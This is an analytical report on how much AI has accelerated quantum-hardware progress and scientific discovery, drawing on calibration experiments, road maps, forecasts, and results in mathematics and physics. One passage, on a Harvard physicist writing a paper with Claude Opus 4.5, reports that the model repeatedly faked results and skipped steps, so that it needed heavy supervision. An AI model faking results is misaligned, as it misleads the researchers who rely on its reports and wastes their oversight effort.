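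### Reinforcement learning on Willow

The strongest evidence that AI improves real quantum hardware comes from *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025). A processor depends on over a thousand control settings, such as the strength and frequency of the microwave pulses that drive each qubit. The right values drift, so operators normally stop the machine to recalibrate it. A large factoring calculation would run for days and could not be stopped for recalibration.

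The team used a learning program that made small random changes to all the settings, counted how often the error-correction checks detected an error, and shifted the settings towards values that led to fewer detections. Each check depends only on nearby gates, so the program could work out which changes helped. In simulations with tens of thousands of settings, it learned just as quickly as with fewer.

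The baseline was hard to beat because Google already had software that calibrates about a hundred qubits automatically, and experts had then tuned the chip extensively by hand. In five runs each on a surface code and a colour code of distance 5, the learning program lowered the logical error rate by about another 20 percent. When the team disturbed some settings on purpose, the program kept the error rate 24 percent lower than fixed settings did and made it 2.4 times steadier. Adjusting the decoder as well raised these gains to 31 percent and 3.5 times.

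The 20 percent reduction can be converted into a rough estimate of time saved. Willow's error rate at distance 7 fell by a factor of 1.85 in the 15 months between Google's two papers. If the learning program contributed a factor of 1.25 (equivalent to a 20 percent reduction), other improvements contributed about 1.48. At that pace, engineers would have needed another eight or nine months to achieve the same reduction without the program. The estimate covers one laboratory and a gain it can make only once, and better conventional software might have achieved part of that gain.

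The effect on machine size is smaller. Under the usual scaling rule, a 20 percent lower logical error rate at distance 5 corresponds to a physical error rate about 7 percent lower. Starting from Willow's 2024 figures, that would reduce the number of qubits needed to limit errors to one in a million rounds from 1,457 to 1,249.

The experiments also consisted of short runs repeated many times. During a single long calculation, the program's trial changes would sometimes make things worse. The team's simulations suggest that the benefits outweigh this harm, but nobody has yet tested this on a long calculation.

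### Calibration by language models

A new chip needs calibration before it can run anything. In *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a team in Beijing gave this work to an AI agent based on a language model. The researchers first supervised it on a single qubit, then let it work on a 16-qubit chip and ask for help when it got stuck. They stored what it learned as written procedures, each with rules for when to accept a result or go back a step.

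On a new 112-qubit chip, the agent calibrated 108 qubits in 4.7 hours, including time for people to reconnect cables. The team estimates that an expert would have taken 18 to 24 hours. In a timed comparison on 16 of the qubits, the agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8, and the two agreed on 14. Most of the time saved came from working without pauses and diagnosing problems immediately.

The agent's work on the whole chip was less thorough. It did not tune each qubit precisely to the frequency where the qubit is least sensitive to magnetic noise, and its qubits kept their phase for a median of 7.9 microseconds, compared with 14.4 for the expert's. It also calibrated only single qubits. Xu and colleagues leave two-qubit gates, which cause more of the errors in these machines, to future work.

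Saving up to 19 hours hardly changes the date of a milestone today. If one version of a chip takes eight months from design to test, that is at most about 0.3 percent of the time. Calibration matters more as machines grow. At the expert's pace of 14.3 minutes per qubit, 100,000 qubits would take 2.7 years of continuous work, while the agent would need about 160 days, or less if it handled more qubits in parallel. But no company would calibrate such a machine by hand, so the agent should be compared with conventional automation of the kind Google already uses. Nobody has published a comparison between that kind of automation and a language model.

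In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a similar agent to maintain a neutral-atom machine with more than 1,000 sites for atoms. Over 90 days it completed more than 850 tasks, including aligning lasers and tuning two-qubit gates. Experimenters started each job and handled anything outside the written procedures, and separate software enforced the safety limits on the lasers. The work shows that an agent can do the job, but it does not show how much time the agent saves, because the team did not compare its speed or the human effort it required with normal operation.

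### Moving atoms into place

Neutral-atom machines hold atoms in laser traps, which catch them at random. In one experiment, only about 65 percent of the traps held an atom. The machine has to move atoms into the gaps before it can calculate. Most laboratories move them one at a time or row by row, so filling the gaps takes longer as the array grows.

In *AI-Enabled Rapid Assembly of Thousands of Defect-Free Neutral Atom Arrays*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) moved all the atoms at once. A device that shapes laser light can shift every trap together, but it needs a new hologram for each of about 20 small steps. Standard methods calculate these holograms too slowly, and atoms escape because the methods do not control the phase of the light. A neural network trained on slower, more precise calculations produced the holograms quickly enough to use during the move.

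The team filled 2,024 of 2,025 sites in their best attempt and 99.6 percent on average after two rounds of sorting. A round takes about 60 milliseconds, and in their simulations it takes no longer for 10,000 atoms than for 1,000. This removes an obstacle that would have become serious in machines large enough for factoring. The method does not improve the gates, and the team did not use the sorted atoms to calculate.

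These experiments all improved the operation of hardware that people had designed and built. None tested whether AI can design a better quantum chip. To test that, a company would have to fabricate an AI-designed chip and a conventional one by the same process and compare their error rates.

### Company road maps

Companies' target dates don't seem to show AI bringing quantum computers forward by years. Several companies aim for 2029. IBM has planned a machine with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates for that year since 2023, and Google said in 2021 that it wanted a useful error-corrected computer by 2029. Quantinuum also aims to have a fault-tolerant machine that year.

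Nearer targets are easier to check. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that IBM's Nighthawk could run circuits with 5,000 gates and that IBM planned to reach 7,500 by the end of the year.

| Company | Target | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7,500 gates, plus a module combining logic and memory, in 2026 | 5,000 gates by August |
| Google | Useful error-corrected computer by 2029 | Distance-7 storage, with 0.077 percent error per round since 2025 |
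| Quantinuum | Fault-tolerant computer by 2029 | Distance-7 storage, distance-5 logical gates |
| QuEra | 100 logical qubits on 10,000 atoms in 2026 | Among companies still pursuing early logical-qubit milestones in August |
| IonQ | More than 256 physical qubits | Still a target in August |

IBM may have postponed at least one milestone. Its road map lists entangling fault-tolerant modules under 2028, but another IBM page lists it under 2027. If the 2028 version is newer, the delay is one year.

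In May 2026, the *Vendor Roadmap Tracker* on Quantum Outpost, a small independent site, listed 92 dated promises from 12 companies. The companies had delivered on 47, missed eight and softened eight. Releasing a chip on time is easier than achieving fault tolerance, so this record is weak evidence about the 2029 targets.

Some companies have announced earlier dates for quantum computers, but none of those discussed here gave AI as its main reason. IonQ accelerated its road map in June 2025 and cited its purchase of two other companies as a main reason. Quantinuum promised fault tolerance "by 2030" in 2024 and now says 2029, although its earlier chart already showed the machine arriving in 2029. The Quantum Insider's *Harvard Researchers* (2026) reports a Harvard group's view that timelines have shortened by five to ten years, as much time as forecasters expect AI to save. The group attributes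 the change to advances in fault tolerance.

AI may have contributed indirectly to progress in quantum hardware, through better error-correcting codes and control. Its contribution is probably small so far, because the two largest hardware advances, on Google's Willow and Quantinuum's Helios, did not depend on it. Google's larger codes outperformed its smaller ones even with a conventional decoder, and Quantinuum got its lowest error rates from better ions, lasers and gates.

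## Forecasts and measured effects of AI on the pace of science

Companies' road maps show little sign that AI has brought quantum computers forward, but companies also use road maps to attract investors. Forecasting sites and expert surveys collect predicted dates from people with less financial interest in the answer. In a few fields, researchers have also started to measure how much AI speeds up their work.

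### Dates for a room-temperature superconductor

SuperC, the consortium that made the kagome superconductors, has the most definite date for a room-temperature superconductor. It wants to make one "within a decade" and has €2.7 million from two foundations, according to Aalto University's *Researchers aim to realize room temperature superconductors*. The university's *Professor Päivi Törmä and the SuperC consortium pursue room-temperature superconductivity* gives the deadline as 2033 and says the consortium began in 2022 and has 14 group leaders and more than 50 researchers. The deadline has not moved as AI has improved, but it is a goal and not a forecast. Törmä says in the university's *How to search for a material that does not yet exist?* that important work with uncertain success is better than minor work that is sure to succeed.

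Metaculus, a website that combines its members' probabilities for future events, opened the question *When will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved?* on 1 August 2023, during the excitement over LK-99. The median answer was February 2049 at one time and November 2051 at another, with 67 forecasters both times. In the February 2049 forecast, the middle half of the probability lay between October 2034 and June 2075, and 22 percent lay after 2080. Because the middle half covers four decades, a shift of two or three years in the median is almost no evidence about AI. Members gave only a 1 percent chance of a commercial application before 2030.

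Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more hopeful than Metaculus forecasters. In 2025, Manifold's *Will we get room temperature superconductors before 2040?* stood at 55 percent, counting only a material that someone has discovered, made and measured by then. The Metaculus quartiles imply a probability of about one third. The Metaculus figure is probably the better guide, because a trader gains little by correcting a price that may not pay out for 14 years.

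### Dates for breaking RSA-2048

Forecasts for quantum computers have moved more. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, has asked experts to estimate the chance that a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours will exist within various periods. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, who write the reports, work for a quantum-security company, but the experts include Peter Shor and other leading researchers. Each expert picks a broad range of likelihood. Averaging the low ends of the ranges gives a pessimistic estimate, and averaging the high ends gives an optimistic one.

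The figures below come from the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* and Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The number of experts for 2023 comes from Ivezic (2026), a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

| Edition | Experts | Within 5 years, optimistic | Within 10 years, pessimistic | Within 10 years, optimistic |
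|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 6% | – | 27% |
| 2023 | 37 | 11% | – | 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 14% | 19% | 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28% | 49% |

The ten-year figure rises in every edition, but it would rise even if nobody changed their mind, because each edition's ten-year window ends a year later. In the 2023 edition, the optimistic estimate rises from 11 percent for 2028 to 31 percent for 2033, or 4 points a year. One more year at that rate gives 35 percent for 2034. The 2024 survey's figure was 34 percent, so the experts had not brought their date forward. The same calculation from the 2024 edition gives 38 percent for 2035, but the 2025 survey's figure was 49 percent. At 4 points a year, the extra 11 points bring the date forward by a little under three years.

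Some of that shift may be noise. The questionnaire's middle range runs from 30 to 70 percent, so one expert moving up into it from the range below adds 40 points to the total, which raises the optimistic average across 26 experts by about 1.5 points. Seven such moves would account for the whole shift. The panel had also lost six members since the previous year, and Ivezic notes that nobody on it was based in China.

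In *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)*, Metaculus members forecast when a quantum computer will first factor any of the RSA numbers, a set of challenge numbers. The smallest has 100 digits, so this is a much easier target than RSA-2048. The median forecast was April 2039 with 98 forecasters and January 2040 with 102. It has since moved to March 2035, with 136 forecasters, and Metaculus lists Gidney's 2025 paper as a top factor.

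In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2022), Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the growth of superconducting quantum computers and were 95 percent confident that RSA-2048 would be safe until 2039. Gidney's later paper cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of twenty, which is equivalent to eight to nine years of growth if machines double in size every two years.

Business analysts give earlier dates. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* describes commercially useful results as feasible within five years and cites progress with logical qubits. Haim Israel, a strategist at Bank of America, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Bank of America strategist* that the bank has brought forward its forecast of when quantum computers will break common encryption to 2030.

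| Forecaster | How the forecaster got the figure | What counts as success | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperC | A consortium's goal | A functioning room-temperature superconductor | 2033 |
| Metaculus | Median of 67 members | Superconductivity at room temperature and ambient pressure | 2049 to 2051 |
| Manifold | Play-money market in 2025 | The same, discovered, made and measured | 55% before 2040 |
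| Mosca and Piani | 26 experts in 2025 | Breaking RSA-2048 in 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years |
| Metaculus | Estimate from 136 members | Factoring any RSA number | March 2035 |
| Sevilla and Riedel | Trend in superconducting hardware to 2022 | Breaking RSA-2048 | At most 5% before 2039 |
| Bank of America | A strategist's statement | Breaking widely used encryption | 2030 |

### Why a moved date does not show that AI moved it

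Of these forecasters, only Israel credits AI with the change. He says AI "has allowed us to have a breakthrough" in the last two to three years, by improving control of the qubits and reducing errors. But he dates the turning point in qubit numbers and error rates to 2022, before Google built its neural decoder or its learning program for Willow.

According to Ivezic, the experts in the 2025 survey pointed instead to Willow, to progress with neutral atoms and trapped ions, and to two papers on factoring, one by Gidney and one by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. People wrote both papers, and Willow's success did not depend on its neural decoder. The survey's earlier results also fit poorly with AI as the cause. Estimates for the mid-2030s dipped in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, from higher levels in 2019 to 2021. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to lower expectations after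 the pandemic, when venture capital was tighter and some research had paused.

AI has not yet made the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fall faster than it was already falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the requirement at a billion qubits in 2012 and 20 million in 2019. With Gidney's figure for 2025, that is a thousandfold reduction in 13 years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year, nearly all of it without AI. Another 18 months at that pace would have brought the requirement to about 450,000 by November 2026. The best AI-assisted design for the same kind of machine still needs 997,192, although it runs faster. Reductions come in jumps, so 18 months is too short a period to judge AI's effect on the trend.

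A forecast made today already includes whatever help the forecaster expects from AI. To estimate how much time AI saves, researchers would have to ask the same experts for a second date, assuming research tools stay as they were in, say, 2020, and measure the gap between the two dates. The Global Risk Institute and Metaculus questions don't include this second scenario.

Predictions about AI itself do not give a date for a superconductor. Speaking at MIT in December 2026, Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, said that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away (Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026)). He expects breakthroughs first in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can verify answers, and thinks that the physical sciences will still need experiments. He also said that current systems cannot propose a hypothesis as original as Riemann's.

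### Mathematics

The acceleration in mathematics is large enough to see without a careful baseline. In mid-2025, the main news was still that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have since solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

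In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42 percent of the results. Within days of the release, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

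Smaller changes in pace are hard to measure even in mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that solutions on the same list sped up in 2024, for reasons it cannot explain. A forecaster who measured AI's effect from 2025 would therefore credit AI with part of a rise that had already begun.

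Some predictions have exceeded even this record. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who said in August that "say 99%" of current questions would be solved by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's model still had no result for about 3,600 of the problems it had tried.

In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. He had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas or AI systems took over applying them.

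### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is closer to what superconductors need. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues' *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that models could not solve most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from current research that would each take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web access it got 46. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

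Most of the problems extend a known method. In one, the agent had to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime, rework it for four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The set includes nine problems on quantum phases of matter and the electronic structure of materials, the areas closest to superconductivity. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once and graded only the final answers.

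The agent's only failure was on an inverse problem, which required it to find the equation behind a given curve. Physicists who study the cuprates have a similar task, since they must infer a mechanism from measurements. But one puzzle is limited evidence of a general weakness, especially as solving it depended partly on reading the question loosely.

Chandra and colleagues also ask why agents that calculate so well have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves. They answer that calculation comes late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and they dwell on uninteresting details when asked for new problems. The researchers could not quantify these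 impressions.

Models score lower when their reasoning is graded. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 63 problems in which a model must derive published results and 43 in which it must work out what follows from changed theoretical conditions. Each part of an answer was marked separately. Five models solved 49 to 68 percent of the first group completely, and 19 to 74 percent of the second without outside tools. Tools helped four of the five with the second group, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained. Such gaps matter little when only a correct number is needed, but they could matter a great deal in a theory of superconductivity, because physicists would rely on the argument to choose which compounds to make.

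A whole project can still go much faster with AI. *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026) describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz wrote a paper with Claude Opus 4.5 in two weeks. He estimates that the project, which he chose, would have taken him three to five months alone, so the speed-up was roughly 6 to 11 times. The model repeatedly faked results and skipped steps, so Schwartz spent more than 50 hours supervising it and did his own calculations as a check. Later models make fewer such errors, which should reduce the supervision required but not the need to decide which project is worth doing.

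### How far quick checking explains the difference

OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 percent of the problems it tried. That is a strong result in mathematics, where a failed attempt takes a few hours of computing and the proof checker Lean can verify a finished proof without a referee. By contrast, a laboratory that makes and tests 50 samples a year would need 80 years for 4,000 attempts. Quick checking also helps in training, because a model can attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the answers that pass.

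Fast, objective tests cannot fully explain where AI speeds up progress, though. METR collected records for seven optimisation problems, such as training a small language model quickly, compressing a text and playing chess. Nearly all have such a test, yet by August 2026 none showed a clear acceleration. For example, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no gain credited to AI. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems, that the problems may suit AI less well, that companies may be keeping their improvements secret, or that the data may be poor. Long-running contests may also have little room left for improvement.

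Counts of discoveries can also mislead. Reported security flaws in the widely used program cURL rose from nine in 2025 to 36 in the first half of 2026, and AI helped find many of them. Across all software, METR cites figures showing that the number of reported flaws grew 45 percent in half a year, while the number attackers are known to have used grew 10 percent. The problem is worse for lists of predicted superconductors because, unlike a reported flaw, a predicted superconductor may not be real.

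An ordinary computer can quickly check most of the theoretical work on quantum computers, so this work could plausibly advance as fast as mathematics has. The AI-assisted factoring circuits of November 2026, which need 70 percent fewer resources than Gidney's, appeared after METR's survey and are better evidence of this than the survey's seven records.

Researchers can quickly check only part of a theory of superconductivity. A computer can score a solution of the Hubbard model, but not how well the model describes a real cuprate. AI systems could therefore quickly produce many careful but incompatible theories. Experimenters would have to choose among them, and each test might take months if it needs a new crystal.

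### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which economists accepted for about six months as a direct measurement of how AI affects a materials laboratory. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for proposing new materials, team by team and in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and the company developed 17 percent more product prototypes.

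In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 44 percent figure therefore provides no evidence, and neither does any later calculation that depends on it.

Giving teams the tool in random order would have been a good design, because the teams still waiting would have shown how many materials scientists found without it. No genuine study of this kind appears to have followed. The laboratory campaigns that made AI-chosen superconductors had no comparison group, and the A-Lab's count of recipes per day measures its speed, not how many useful materials it finds. Counts of papers are no substitute either. METR found that monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but warns against treating submissions as discoveries.

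The best remaining controlled comparisons are two tests in quantum hardware, one of Google's learning program and one of the Beijing team's calibration agent. Each measures only a single step. Nobody has yet measured how much sooner AI helps a laboratory find a better superconductor or a company finish a better quantum processor.
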